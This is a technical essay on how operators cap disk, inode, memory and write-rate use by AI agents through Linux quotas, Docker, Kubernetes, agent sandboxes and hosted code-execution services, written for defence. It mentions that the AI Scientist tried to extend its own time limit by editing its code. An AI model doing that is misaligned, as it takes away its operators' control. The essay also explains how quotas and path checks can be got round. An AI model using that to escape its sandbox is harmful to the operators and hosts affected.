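Even a large number of wasted tokens takes up little disk space. At about four bytes per token, the 81,830 tokens that Llama wrote per request in the *Beyond Max Tokens* tests are roughly 330 KB. If the harness saved all of it, filling a 10 GB disk would take about 30,000 such requests. But a shell command of a few dozen tokens can write 10 GB in 20 seconds on a drive that accepts 500 MB per second, and neither a token budget nor a spending cap would detect anything unusual.

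The other limits in *Bounded Autonomy* don't prevent this either. At the same speed, a single tool call could write 60 GB within its 120-second limit. The limit on the size of tool results applies only to what the tool returns to the model, and a command that fills the disk may return nothing.

Repeated calls can waste both tokens and disk space. If a malicious tool causes an agent to repeat a download, each call may leave another file on disk. A cap on calls then limits disk use only if file size is also capped. Even with both caps, a run could store a lot of data. For example, 400 calls at AutoGPT's limit of 100 MB per download could store 40 GB.

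Rebilling has no direct equivalent on disk, since a file takes up the same space however often the agent reads it. The exception is a harness that logs every complete request, because each entry repeats the whole history. Such a log grows by the same formula as the bill, although the 20-call example would add only about 4 MB.

Reserving space before using it would work well for storage. Suppose an agent has 100 MB left and starts two downloads of up to 100 MB each. If the harness only checks the remaining allowance before each download, it may allow both. If it reserves 100 MB for the first, it rejects the second until it knows how much space is left.

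A budget that never renews is too strict for disk space, because deleting a file makes room for another. A disk budget should instead limit how much the agent currently stores, and opening a new chat session shouldn't reset the count. The token model fits write endurance better, since deleting a file doesn't undo the wear from writing it.

All these counts depend on the harness detecting each write. Disk filling isn't among the 13 behaviours in *MalTool*, but code that can encrypt a user's files can also create new ones. It does this without using the agent's file tools, so only the operating system or a sandbox around the tool can limit how much it writes.

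## Storage limits in Linux, Docker and Kubernetes

Every write to a disk goes through the operating system's kernel, so a limit there works even if the harness doesn't detect the write. Linux has several such limits, and Docker, which runs programs in containers, mostly provides a convenient way to set them. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, instead measures how much each group of containers has stored and stops any group that has exceeded its limit.

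### A limit on each file

The simplest Linux limit, RLIMIT_FSIZE, caps the size of any file a process creates. When a process tries to extend a file beyond the cap, the kernel sends a signal that ends the process by default, according to *setrlimit(2)*. A program can catch the signal, but the write still fails with an error.

A limit on file size would stop a single enormous download or a script that writes to one file forever. But the kernel checks each file separately, so with a limit of 1 GB a process can still write fifty files of 1 GB each, or any number of empty ones.

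Child processes inherit the limit, so a script can't escape it by launching another script. If the harness runs shell commands as separate processes, the operator should set the limit on those. If the limit is set on the harness itself, an oversized file could end the whole agent instead of one command.

### Quotas for users and directories

Disk quotas limit a user's total disk usage. The kernel's documentation, *Quota subsystem*, describes limits on both space and the number of inodes, each with a soft and a hard threshold. A user may exceed the soft limit for a grace period but can't normally exceed the hard one. Only the hard limit is much use against an untrusted agent, which can fill a disk long before a grace period of several days ends.

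A user quota counts all the files that one account owns on a file system, in any directory. Each file system on a machine needs its own quota. Agents that run under the same account share that account's quotas.

A project quota counts the files in a directory, regardless of who owns them. The administrator gives the directory a numeric project ID, which new files inside it inherit. The kernel keeps a running total of the blocks and inodes for each ID, so it doesn't have to search the directory to measure usage. XFS introduced project quotas, and Linux added them to ext4 in 2016, according to the Kubernetes design document *KEP-1029*.

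With both kinds of quota, the kernel refuses any write that would exceed the hard limit. XFS may refuse a write slightly early because it first reserves the most space the operation could need. According to *xfs_quota(8)*, this is typically tens of blocks more than the operation ends up using.

A user who reaches a user quota gets "Quota exceeded", but XFS usually reports "No space left on device" for a project quota, according to a developer discussion archived by Openwall (2020). An administrator who reads only the second message may think the whole disk is full. XFS also shows the project quota as the size of the disk, so an agent that checks free space sees how much of its quota is left.

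A refused write can also destroy existing data. *xfs_quota(8)* warns that text editors often empty the old version of a file before the write fails, so both versions may be lost. An agent that rewrites its notes in place can lose them the same way. It can avoid this by writing the new version to a temporary file and renaming that file once the write succeeds, but both versions must fit within the storage limit.

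Administrators should also check that quotas are enforced. XFS can track usage without enforcing limits, in which case its reports show correct totals but usage can still exceed the quota.

### Which limits root can exceed

Linux divides the rights of root, the super-user account, into units called capabilities. The CAP_SYS_RESOURCE capability lets a process override disk quotas, raise its own resource limits and use reserved blocks on ext file systems, according to *capabilities(7)*. Root processes normally have this capability, but root inside a standard Docker container lacks it unless the operator adds it or starts the container in privileged mode.

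The two common file systems, ext4 and XFS, treat the capability differently. The kernel developer Konstantin (2017) explained in an email that ext4 ignores hard limits for any process that has the capability, whereas XFS seems to disregard the capability and enforce the limits. In a test from the same discussion, a root process could not copy a 4 GB file on XFS under a project quota of 1 GB.

The test result is compatible with *xfs_quota(8)*, even though the manual states that XFS never enforces limits on the super-user. That statement is about quotas attached to user ID zero, and the manual adds that group and project ID zero are exempt too. A project quota depends on which project a file belongs to, not on who writes it.

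| Limit | Can a root process with CAP_SYS_RESOURCE exceed it? |
|---|---|
| Size of a single file | Yes, by raising the limit |
| User or project quota on ext4 | Yes |
| User quota on XFS | Yes, for files that root owns |
| Project quota on XFS, with an ID other than zero | No |
| Blocks reserved on ext4 | Yes, it may use them |
| Size of a separate volume | No |

The exemption on ext4 is deliberate. The kernel developer Jan Kara (2018) wrote that root should be able to exceed a space limit. This makes more sense for an administrator repairing a full system than for a container whose program runs as root. According to a kernel patch listed by syzbot, a system that tests Linux code automatically, the exemption "defeats the purpose" of project quotas on container volumes. The patch description also gives the case of a network file server that can grant the capability to root on another machine,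 whose writes then exceed the quota without any error.

Sources disagree about whether a program without root privileges can also get around a project quota by assigning its files to a different project. *xfs_quota(8)* states that only a privileged user can change a file's project ID. However, in a message archived by Openwall (2020), a developer recalls kernel developer Dave Chinner arguing that project quotas are supposed to let anyone do this, at least outside a user namespace. A user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs, so that root inside the container can be an ordinary user outside it.

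The developers' account is probably closer to how the kernel behaves. Wang Shilong, who changed ext4 to follow the XFS rule, warned that ordinary users could otherwise easily break project quotas. The rule blocks changes from inside a user namespace, and Kubernetes requires a user namespace before it relies on project quotas to measure storage. An operator who uses a project quota to contain an untrusted agent should therefore also run the agent in a user namespace.

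### Separate volumes and files in memory

A fixed-size volume is cruder than a quota but harder to get around. An agent that can write only to a 20 GB partition can't store more than 20 GB, whatever rights it has. With the usual ext4 settings, the partition also has only about 1.2 million inodes, so creating too many empty files can't affect other volumes.

However, space that one agent doesn't use is unavailable to the others. Administrators often avoid this waste with volumes that take up disk space only as they fill. Ten such volumes of 20 GB on a 100 GB disk work until the agents together store 100 GB. Writes then fail on all ten volumes, although each agent is within its limit.

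Another option is tmpfs, a file system that keeps files in memory instead of on disk. By default, a tmpfs can use up to half of the machine's memory, so an operator should set a smaller size. Its contents count towards the memory limit of the container that writes them. If the container reaches that limit, the kernel may kill one of its processes, but the files remain in memory until something deletes them or removes the file system.

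### Limits on speed

A cgroup can limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes uses, how many processes the group contains, and how fast they read from and write to disk, in bytes or operations per second. But it can't limit how much data they store, as Kubernetes' *KEP-361* notes.

A lower write rate gives an operator more time to react but doesn't stop the disk from filling. An agent fills an empty 10 GB disk in 20 seconds at 500 MB per second and in over eight minutes at 20 MB per second.

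A rate limit can also reduce wear, but the rate would have to be very low. The log churn on Rui Fan's machine averaged 20 MB per second, so a cap at that level would have done little. To make a drive rated for 600 TB last five years of continuous writing, the cap would have to be:

600,000,000 MB ÷ (5 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.8 MB per second

Most agents need to write faster than this for short periods, even if their average rate is far lower. The cap would slow every download and software build in order to prevent damage that takes months to occur.

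Linux usually holds new data in memory before writing it to disk. The older version of cgroups couldn't attribute these delayed writes to the right group, so its limits missed much of the write traffic. The current version can attribute them on the common file systems, including ext4 and XFS. Neither version counts a write against the agent if a process outside the agent's cgroup writes on the agent's behalf.

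### What Docker limits by default

Docker starts a container from an image, a read-only set of files, and stores the container's changes in a writable layer on the host's disk. By default, Docker doesn't cap the size of this layer, so one container can fill the disk that holds every other container's layer and often the host's own files.

Docker's `--storage-opt size` option caps the size of a container's writable layer. With overlay2, long the usual storage driver, the option works only if Docker's files are on XFS with project quotas enabled. On ext4, a common setup, Docker refuses to start a container with this option. Because support depends on the storage driver, an operator should test the cap by trying to write past it.

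The cap limits how many bytes a container can store, but not how many files it can create. In a copy of Docker's version 25 source code published by the storage company NetApp, Docker gives the container a project ID and sets its block limits to the chosen size, but sets no limit on inodes. An agent could create ten million empty files in a container with a 10 GB cap, and hardly any of the space they use would count toward the cap. Each XFS inode takes 512 bytes by default, so the files would use about 5 GB of the disk. XFS does not charge that space to the project because inodes are part of the file system and not of any file's contents.

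When a container modifies a file from its image, Docker's file system first copies the whole file into the writable layer. An agent that appends one line to a 4 GB dataset in the image therefore uses 4 GB of its storage cap.

More seriously, the cap doesn't cover host directories mounted in the container or Docker's own volumes. People often mount a project directory so that a coding agent's edits survive when the container is gone. The agent's files then go straight to the host's disk, and a 10 GB cap on the container may apply only where the agent rarely writes.

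The operator can close this gap by putting a project quota on the host directory or placing the directory on a separate volume. The operator can also start the container with `--read-only`, which blocks writes to the container's own file system. The agent can then write only to the locations the operator has mounted, and each can have its own limit.

Docker also saves whatever a container's main program prints. Its default log format, `json-file`, has no size limit unless the operator sets one, which is how AutoGPT's container logs could fill a disk. The `max-size` option makes Docker start a new file at a given size, and `max-file` sets how many files it keeps. With 10 MB and three files, a container's logs take up about 30 MB. `max-file` has no effect unless `max-size` is also set. Existing containers keep their old settings until the operator recreates them. Docker's alternative `local`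 format rotates logs by default and keeps about 100 MB per container.

### How Kubernetes measures and evicts

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, on machines called nodes. The containers in a pod share storage and a network connection. On each node, a program called the kubelet starts the pods and checks on them. Operators can give each container a request and a limit for ephemeral storage, meaning local disk space that a pod can lose when it stops. Kubernetes uses the request to find a node with enough room, and the kubelet stops the pod if a container exceeds its limit.

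Kubernetes' *Local ephemeral storage*, for version 1.36, lists what the kubelet counts as storage use: the containers' writable layers, their logs, and emptyDir volumes. An emptyDir is a directory that starts empty and that the pod's containers can share. A memory-backed emptyDir counts as memory use instead.

The kubelet stops, or evicts, a pod in any of three cases:

- A container's writable layer and logs exceed that container's limit.
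- An emptyDir exceeds its own size limit.
- All the pod's storage together exceeds the sum of its containers' limits.

In an example from Kubernetes (2022), a pod can use up to 12 GiB of storage in total but only 5 GiB in its emptyDir. If an agent saves 6 GiB there, the kubelet evicts the pod even though it has used only half its overall limit.

Eviction is much harsher than a quota. An agent that reaches a quota gets an error and may be able to delete files and continue. Evicting a pod stops all its containers, including any helpers, usually without time to save work. Many deployments then start a replacement pod automatically, which may fill up in the same way if the harness retries the same request.

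### The overshoot

The kubelet also acts only after a pod has exceeded its limit. By default, it checks whether to evict anything every 10 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*. At 500 MB per second, an agent can write this much between two checks:

500 MB × 10 = 5 GB

The real overshoot can be much larger, because the kubelet doesn't measure every pod's storage at every check. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)* gives a default of one minute for calculating and storing the disk use of the pods' volumes, and the settings reference for version 1.36 from Kubernetes gives the same default. Checks within that minute may use the old figure:

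500 MB × 60 = 30 GB

On a faster drive, a pod may write 50 GB or more before the kubelet detects it, according to *KEP-1029*. A pod with a 2 GB limit could therefore fill a node that has 30 GB free. Measuring more often would reduce the overshoot, but the kubelet normally measures usage by scanning directories, which adds to the disk load and is slow when they contain many files.

The kubelet's usual directory search also misses deleted files that a program still has open. These files take up space but no longer appear in any directory, so a pod can exceed its limit without triggering an eviction.

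Kubernetes uses project quotas only to measure storage use, though enforcing them would solve both problems. The kernel's count is faster to read and includes deleted files that are still open. The design sets the quota too high to block any writes, at about nine billion gigabytes on XFS. This measurement is off by default in version 1.36 and requires a user namespace. *KEP-1029* leaves enforcement to future work.

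### Protection for the whole node

Kubernetes has a second check that doesn't depend on any pod's limit. By default, the kubelet starts freeing space when less than 10% of a node's main file system is available, or less than 5% of its inodes. It first removes dead containers and unused images, then evicts pods if that isn't enough. Because this check measures free space, it also counts the space held by files that are deleted but still open.

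An agent writing 500 MB per second would fill the last 10% of a 100 GB disk in 20 seconds, so a check every 10 seconds could catch it in time. It would fill the last 10% of a 20 GB disk in four seconds, possibly before the next check. Small nodes therefore need a higher free-space threshold.

Kubernetes is weaker at limiting the number of files, because it has no request or limit for the inodes a pod uses. A 100 GB ext4 disk with the usual settings has about 305,000 inodes left at the 5% threshold. An agent that creates 1,000 files a second would take about five minutes to use them up, which gives the kubelet plenty of time to respond. An agent that creates more than about 30,000 files a second could use them up between two of the kubelet's checks.

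The kubelet then also has to choose which pod to evict. For disk space, the choice depends on how far each pod's usage exceeds its request. Pods can't request inodes, so the kubelet uses the priority the operator gave each pod. An agent that handles untrusted input should therefore have a lower priority than the services beside it. Otherwise the kubelet may evict one of them while the agent continues to create files.

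By default, Kubernetes rotates container logs at 10 MiB per file and keeps up to five files. It checks their size only every 10 seconds, so a container that prints very fast can briefly exceed the resulting 50 MiB limit by a wide margin.

Several configuration mistakes can switch off these protections without an obvious error:

- If an operator changes one of the default eviction thresholds, the kubelet sets the others to zero unless a separate setting tells it to keep them. Raising the threshold for disk space can therefore remove the one for inodes.
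- Kubernetes reads `400m` of storage as 0.4 bytes. The operator probably meant `400M` or `400Mi`.
- An administrator can cap the total storage for a namespace, which is a group of pods, but Kubernetes doesn't enforce this cap if the pods have no storage limits of their own.
- If the node's disks have a layout that the kubelet doesn't support, it ignores the pods' storage limits and only reacts when free space runs low.

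By default, a pod can also run as many processes as the node can handle. An operator who needs a firm storage limit on Kubernetes can give the agent a separate volume whose size the storage system enforces. The agent then gets an error when the volume is full, and its writes don't use up the node's disk.

### A configuration for untrusted files

The following example uses Docker on a single Linux server, because its limits can take effect before the data reaches the disk. The agent downloads documents from the internet, unpacks them and converts them to text. The server has one disk for the system and a 100 GB XFS disk for the agents' work. Each task gets its own container and a directory on the XFS disk with a separate project ID.

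| Resource | Limit per task | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 5 GB | XFS project quota, `bhard` |
| Number of files | 100,000 | XFS project quota, `ihard` |
| Size of one file | 1 GB | `--ulimit fsize` |
| Write rate | 20 MB per second | `--device-write-bps` |
| Temporary files in memory | 256 MB and 10,000 files | `--tmpfs` with `size` and `nr_inodes` |
| Memory, including those files | 2 GB | `--memory` and `--memory-swap` |
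| Processes | 200 | `--pids-limit` |
| Logs | Three files of 10 MB | `max-size` and `max-file` |
| Lifetime | One hour | A timer outside the container |

The agent runs in a user namespace as an ordinary user with no capabilities, and the container's own file system is read-only, so the agent can write only to its directory and the small in-memory file system. When the hour ends, the timer stops the container, the harness copies out the results the user asked for, and a clean-up program deletes the rest.

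As with AutoGPT's limits, the operator also has to cap the number of tasks. Keeping 10 GB free for the file system's own records gives:

(100 GB − 10 GB) ÷ 5 GB = 18 tasks

If all 18 write at full speed, they use 360 MB per second, which a 500 MB per second drive can handle. Together they may also use up to 36 GB of memory.

Suppose the agent tries to write 50 GB to one file. At 20 MB per second, the file reaches its 1 GB limit after about 50 seconds, and the kernel kills the program writing it. If the agent then splits the data into smaller files, the directory reaches its 5 GB limit after about 250 seconds of writing in total, and further writes fail with "No space left on device". The other tasks still have their full allowances. In a Kubernetes pod with the same 5 GB limit but no limit on write speed, the agent could have stored 30 GB or more before the kubelet stopped it.

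The agent can still write all 50 GB if it deletes files as it goes. This takes at least 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, and never uses more than 5 GB at once. The operator would want this for a task that processes large files one at a time.

If the agent tries to create ten million empty files, the quota stops it at 100,000, which it reaches in 100 seconds at 1,000 files a second. The inodes use about 50 MB of the disk, so if all 18 tasks do the same, they use less than 1 GB of the reserve. The agent can't create more files until it deletes some, but it can still write to existing ones.

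A limit of 100,000 files is generous for documents but could be too low for a coding agent, since the libraries for a large web project can contain nearly that many files. The operator could raise the limit to 500,000 for coding tasks. The inodes for 18 tasks would then take up at most 4.6 GB, which still fits in the reserve.

This configuration doesn't limit how fast Docker writes logs to disk. If the agent's program prints endless log lines as ordinary output, Docker rotates the logs and never stores more than about 30 MB. But Docker's background service writes these files, and it runs outside the container's cgroup, so the limit of 20 MB per second doesn't apply. If the service keeps up with 100 MB of output per second, it writes 360 GB in an hour, which wears the drive even though the log stays small, as with Codex.

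To prevent this, the operator can turn off Docker's log for the container with `--log-driver none` and send the output to a file in the agent's directory. The write rate and the quota then apply. After about 50 seconds of continuous output, the file reaches 1 GB and the kernel ends the program writing to it. If the program should keep running, the harness can rotate the file.

The configuration limits only what happens inside the container. If the harness runs outside the container and downloads files or keeps transcripts there, it needs its own directory with a quota separate from the agent's. Otherwise, an agent that fills its allowance could also stop the harness from recording what happened.

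These settings also don't limit the total amount written over weeks. If attackers keep all 18 places busy at full speed, they write 31 TB a day and reach a drive's 600 TB endurance rating in about 19 days. Preventing this would require a daily limit on the bytes each user writes, which neither Docker nor the quota system offers. The kernel counts the bytes each cgroup writes, so a separate program could add them up and refuse new tasks from a user who has reached the day's limit.

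## What the sandboxes of coding agents and code-execution services limit

The Docker configuration for untrusted files restricted where the agent could write, with a read-only file system, and how much it could write, with a quota. Product descriptions often use "sandbox" to mean only the first kind of restriction. For example, Anthropic introduced the software behind the sandbox of its coding agent, Claude Code, as a way to define which directories and network hosts an agent can access.

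Whether anything stops an agent from filling the disk depends largely on whether the code runs on the user's computer or on a provider's.

### Claude Code

Claude Code runs shell commands on the user's own machine. Its sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, the operating system enforces it on each shell command and every process the command starts. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows.

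By default, sandboxed commands can write to three places:

- the working directory and everything below it
- a temporary directory for that user
- any other directories the user has added

In its sandbox guide, as of October 2026, Anthropic explains how to restrict file paths, network domains and access to passwords and keys, but doesn't mention a cap on disk space, the number of files or the write rate. A cap may still exist, but relying on an undocumented limit is risky. Without one, a script that writes 500 MB per second only to the working directory would fill 100 GB of free space in 200 seconds.

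The sandbox may even make an accident slightly more likely. In one of the sandbox's two modes, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval. This spares the user many prompts about harmless commands, but a user asked to approve each command might notice one that copies an enormous dataset. Reading commands would help only in some cases, though, because the command that starts a script shows little about how much the script will write.

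The sandbox also doesn't cover everything Claude Code writes. The built-in tools for editing and creating files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so people who need it have to exempt its commands, which store the images and volumes they create in Docker's own storage. If the sandbox can't start because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed, though a setting makes it exit instead.

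Sandboxed commands can't change Claude Code's settings files, even inside directories where they may otherwise write, so they can't loosen the sandbox by editing those files. This kind of protection would be useful for any limit. The AI Scientist, for example, tried to extend its own time limit by editing its code.

### OpenAI Codex

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux, and a separate sandbox that OpenAI built for Windows. The restrictions cover both Codex's own file operations and the commands it starts, such as package managers and test runners.

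Codex's default mode for local work, `workspace-write`, lets it edit files within the workspace. In an earlier version of the documentation, OpenAI (2025) defined the workspace as the current directory plus temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Users can add further directories. OpenAI's *Permissions* says the built-in workspace profile keeps the workspace's `.codex` folder read-only unless the user overrides this.

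As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Sandbox* doesn't mention a cap on disk space, file count or write rate. People who want a storage limit for Claude Code or Codex can set one outside the agent. On Linux, they can put the project on a separate volume or under a quota. On a Mac, they can put it on a volume with a maximum size. The temporary directory needs its own limit, or the agent can still fill the main disk by writing there.

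A more thorough solution is to run the whole agent program in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic recommends this to people who also want to restrict Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers. A single storage limit can then cover both the agent's files and the harness's logs, except in directories mounted from the host.

### Hosted services

Many developers instead let the model run code on a provider's computers. A runaway script then can't fill the developer's own disk, and the provider has good reason to set limits, because other customers' code may run on the same machines.

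The table lists published limits, so a dash doesn't mean that a service has no limit. The figures come from Anthropic's *Code execution tool*; OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* and guide to its hosted sandboxes; Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart*, *Code Execution troubleshooting* and *Execute code with the Gemini API*; and Alibaba Cloud's pricing information.

| Service | As of | Disk | Memory | Processors | Time limit |
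|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic code execution | September 2026 | 5 GiB | 5 GiB | 1 | 90 seconds for some Python code |
| OpenAI Code Interpreter | November 2026 | – | 1 GB by default, up to 64 GB | – | – |
| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes | October 2026 | – | 4 GB by default, or 1 or 16 GB | 2 by default, or 1 or 4 | – |
| Google Agent Engine | Undated | – | 1.5 GB by default, or 4 GB | 2 by default, or 4 | 300 seconds |
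| Google Gemini code execution | August 2025 | – | – | – | 30 seconds |
| Alibaba Cloud Agent Sandbox | Undated | 30 GiB free while running, more for a fee | Customer's choice | Customer's choice | – |

Anthropic's service is the only one in this table with a fixed disk size. A script that writes 500 MB per second would fill its 5 GiB in about 11 seconds. Anthropic also stops any tool call that exceeds a maximum time, but it doesn't say what that maximum is. The 90-second limit applies to each block of Python when the model's code calls other tools.

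The agent gets a specific error if a call takes too long or a command's output is too large. Anthropic's list of error codes has none for a full disk, so a developer should test what the agent receives in that case.

OpenAI lets customers choose the amount of memory but doesn't give a disk size for either of its services. Its guide to the hosted shell includes an example prompt for showing the container's disk usage. A developer could find the disk size in a similar way, although OpenAI could change an undocumented size without notice.

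Google limits everything sent in one request or returned in one response to 100 MB, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution*. This doesn't necessarily limit the files that code creates and uses within the sandbox. The 300-second time limit wouldn't protect the disk either, since a script writing 500 MB per second could write 150 GB in that time. The Gemini tool is more restricted. It runs only Python, according to Google's *Code execution*, and the 2025 documentation says it doesn't support file input or output.

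On Alibaba Cloud, an agent that stores too much can run up a bill. While the sandbox is running, the first 30 GiB of temporary storage is free and the customer pays for the rest. A hibernating sandbox costs nothing for processors or memory, but Alibaba charges for all of its storage, including the first 30 GiB. An agent that fills its disk and goes idle therefore keeps costing money until somebody deletes the files or the sandbox.

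### When providers delete the files

AgentDoS found that stored data was most dangerous when the agent never deleted it. Hosted services eventually delete it, but this can take anywhere from minutes to weeks.

OpenAI's Code Interpreter discards all of a container's data after 20 minutes without use, and the customer can't recover it. However, any operation on the container, even a request for its status, restarts the 20 minutes. A monitoring program that checks each container every ten minutes would therefore keep all the containers and their files.

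OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents last longer. While a sandbox is connected, regular signals keep it running, even between the user's messages. OpenAI may delete it once activity and signals have stopped for an hour. A task continues to run even if the developer's application stops listening for results, so OpenAI recommends deleting the session explicitly. Users can still download files from the sandbox's output folder after the sandbox expires, because OpenAI publishes copies of them.

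Anthropic's containers expire 30 days after they are created. Each request gets a new container unless the application asks for an earlier one, so files accumulate only in applications that reuse containers. If an application reuses one container for all its users and somebody fills it, waiting doesn't help, because Anthropic saves the container's state after about five minutes of inactivity and restores it for the next request. The application can recover by starting a new container, but it loses access to the old files once the old container expires. Giving each user a separate container prevents one user from filling the container that others depend on.

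Google Cloud keeps a sandbox's state for up to 14 days, and developers can set a shorter period. Runloop, an independent provider, also lets developers set a sandbox's maximum lifetime, and recommends doing so in case their application crashes and can't shut the sandbox down.

Limiting each container doesn't cap the total that a customer's containers use, just as AutoGPT's limit for each task didn't protect the whole server. Oracle's *Code Interpreter* has a shared memory limit of 64 GB, which a customer can divide into sixty-four containers of 1 GB, one of 64 GB, or something in between. A shared disk limit could work the same way. A developer whose application serves many users would still need a limit for each user.

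### Which disk fills up

Providers' methods of isolating agents differ in how well they protect against hostile code. The risk of resource exhaustion depends mostly on where the agent's files are stored.

Under process restrictions such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap, the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the user's computer and share its disk, memory and processors with other programs. A container without a quota also shares the host's disk.

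A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that runs between the agent and the host's kernel. It handles most of the requests that the agent's code would normally send to the host's kernel. This makes it harder for hostile code to attack the host, but the files an agent creates still take up the host's disk or memory, so the operator needs the same storage limits as with an ordinary container.

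A virtual machine has its own kernel and a virtual disk. If the disk has a fixed size, it works like a separate volume, so the agent can use up its space or inodes without making the host's file system unusable. The operator normally sets the machine's memory and number of processors too.

The host can still run out of space if the operator creates more virtual disks than it can hold or shares a host folder with the agent. Constant overwriting also wears out the physical drive.

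The software developer Simon Willison describes how Anthropic uses three of these methods in different products. The chat service Claude.ai runs code under gVisor, Claude Code uses process restrictions, and the desktop agent Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine. A runaway script in Claude Code could therefore fill the user's whole disk. In Cowork, it could fill only the virtual disk, provided that disk has a fixed size and the script doesn't write to a shared folder.

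A product's terminology doesn't always make clear whether its sandbox is a container or a virtual machine. For example, OpenAI calls Code Interpreter's environment a container but describes it as a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

### How much memory coding agents need

Each of these methods still requires someone to choose the size of the limit. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and processor time coding agents use and found that both vary too much for a fixed limit to fit well.

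The team ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on 111 software-engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench collection. They repeated 33 of these tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 144 runs. Each run had its own container without resource limits, and the team recorded its memory and processor use every second.

Claude Code itself used about 185 MB of memory, and most of the variation came from the commands it started. Running a project's tests or installing software typically raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, in bursts of one to two seconds. Commands for the version-control program Git added only 13.5 MB on average.

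In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, or 15.4 times the average. Zheng and colleagues use this ratio to characterise coding agents in general, although it comes from a single run. It does show how much the choice of limit matters. On the study's machine, which had 128 GB of memory, the number of such agents that fit is:

- 128,000 MB ÷ 4,060 MB ≈ 31 agents, if each one reserves its peak
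- 128,000 MB ÷ 264 MB ≈ 484 agents, if each one reserves its average

The first choice usually leaves more than 90% of the memory idle, while under the second, the kernel kills an agent's processes as soon as the agent runs a demanding test. OpenAI's 1 GB default and Google's 1.5 GB default would both be too small for this task. A 4 GB sandbox would barely be enough, and Anthropic's 5 GiB would be sufficient.

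An operator can't easily predict which agents will need more memory. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. The number of turns in the conversation had almost no correlation with peak memory, so a token budget is a poor guide to how much memory a task will need.

Retries also make it harder to choose a memory limit. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Memory from earlier attempts, up to 502 MB, sometimes stayed in use, so a limit high enough for the first attempt may be too low for a later one.

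Killing an agent that exceeds its limit is also more disruptive than restarting a typical web service. The agent loses its conversation, and starting the container and the agent program took 31% to 48% of the total time in these runs. The new run may take a completely different approach to the task.

### Limits for each command

Zheng and colleagues propose a system, also called AgentCgroup, that sets limits for individual commands instead of the whole container. It works as follows:

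1. Before running a command, the agent may state whether it expects to need a lot of memory or only a little.
2. A small program around the shell puts the command in its own cgroup and sets a memory limit based on that estimate.
3. If memory runs short, code inside the Linux kernel slows down the less important commands. If that isn't enough, it pauses them.
4. If the system still has to kill a command, it tells the agent in plain language how much memory the command used and suggests a smaller one, such as running only some of the tests.

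The team tested AgentCgroup's kernel part by replaying the recorded memory use of three agent runs at 50 times the original speed. The runs together needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of them. With it, all three finished, and the most important one took only 2.8% longer.

This early result comes from replays without live agents, so it doesn't show whether a model estimates its needs well or makes good use of the feedback. An agent under an attacker's influence could also overstate its memory needs for every command, so the operator would still need a firm limit on each agent's total memory.

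### Applying this to disk space

The study gives the sizes of the container images, which hold the operating system files, libraries and code for each task, but it didn't measure how much the agents wrote to disk. A typical image was about 3.5 GB and the largest was 17.3 GB. All the images together came to 456 GB, so a server that keeps every image could run short of space before any agent creates a file.

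Disk needs vary widely too. Anthropic's 5 GiB would be ample for most literature reviews, but each built copy of the iOS developer's app took up to 30 GB. An operator who sets one limit for both must either block the app or allow every literature review to store up to 30 GB.

Slowing or pausing an agent would help less with disk space than with memory. A burst of memory use usually ends within seconds, so an agent that waits briefly can continue once another has released its memory. Files remain until something deletes them, so if several agents have filled a disk and the system pauses one, that agent may wait forever for space.

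The harness should give the agent more useful feedback than "No space left on device". For example, it could report that the last command wrote 4 GB of test results and that 200 MB of the agent's allowance remains. The agent could then delete the results it no longer needs and run fewer tests at a time.

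## File tools with fewer rights: the MCP filesystem server and YoloFS

An agent that doesn't need a command line can work through file tools, which let the operator control each operation. Least privilege for writing files covers what the agent may do, where it may write and how much it may store. The MCP project's filesystem server limits the agent's operations and where it can write, but not how much it can store.

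### Fourteen tools and no size limit

The MCP filesystem server is a small program that gives a model tools for working with files on the machine where it runs. The Model Context Protocol project publishes it as one of its example servers, which it describes as educational and not "production-ready solutions". People still use it for real work, and Claude users have been able to add it as an extension since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026).

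| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Reading contents | `read_text_file`, `read_media_file`, `read_multiple_files` and the older `read_file` |
| Listing and searching | `list_directory`, `list_directory_with_sizes`, `directory_tree`, `search_files`, `get_file_info`, `list_allowed_directories` |
| Writing | `write_file`, `edit_file`, `create_directory`, `move_file` |

An agent that only answers questions about documents needs none of the four writing tools. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation, explains how to run the server in Docker with a read-only directory, where all writes fail.

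The MCP filesystem server works only inside allowed directories. The operator can list these when starting the server, or the client (the application that connects the model to the server) can send its own list. The client's list replaces the operator's, so an operator who has allowed a single output folder should also check what the client sends.

Before each operation, the server checks that the path is inside an allowed directory. Version 2025.7.1 fixed two flaws in this check. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) reports that the server compared only the beginning of the path, so permission for `/srv/agent` could also cover `/srv/agent-old`. The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* involved symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location. Either flaw could have let an agent store files where a quota on the allowed directory didn't count them, as path traversal did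 in SuperAGI.

Nothing in the server's code limits how much an agent writes. In the copy published by Glama, a directory of MCP servers, `write_file` takes a path and the text to write, and sets no maximum length for the text. The server checks the path, writes the text and reports success, without tracking the number of files or total bytes written.

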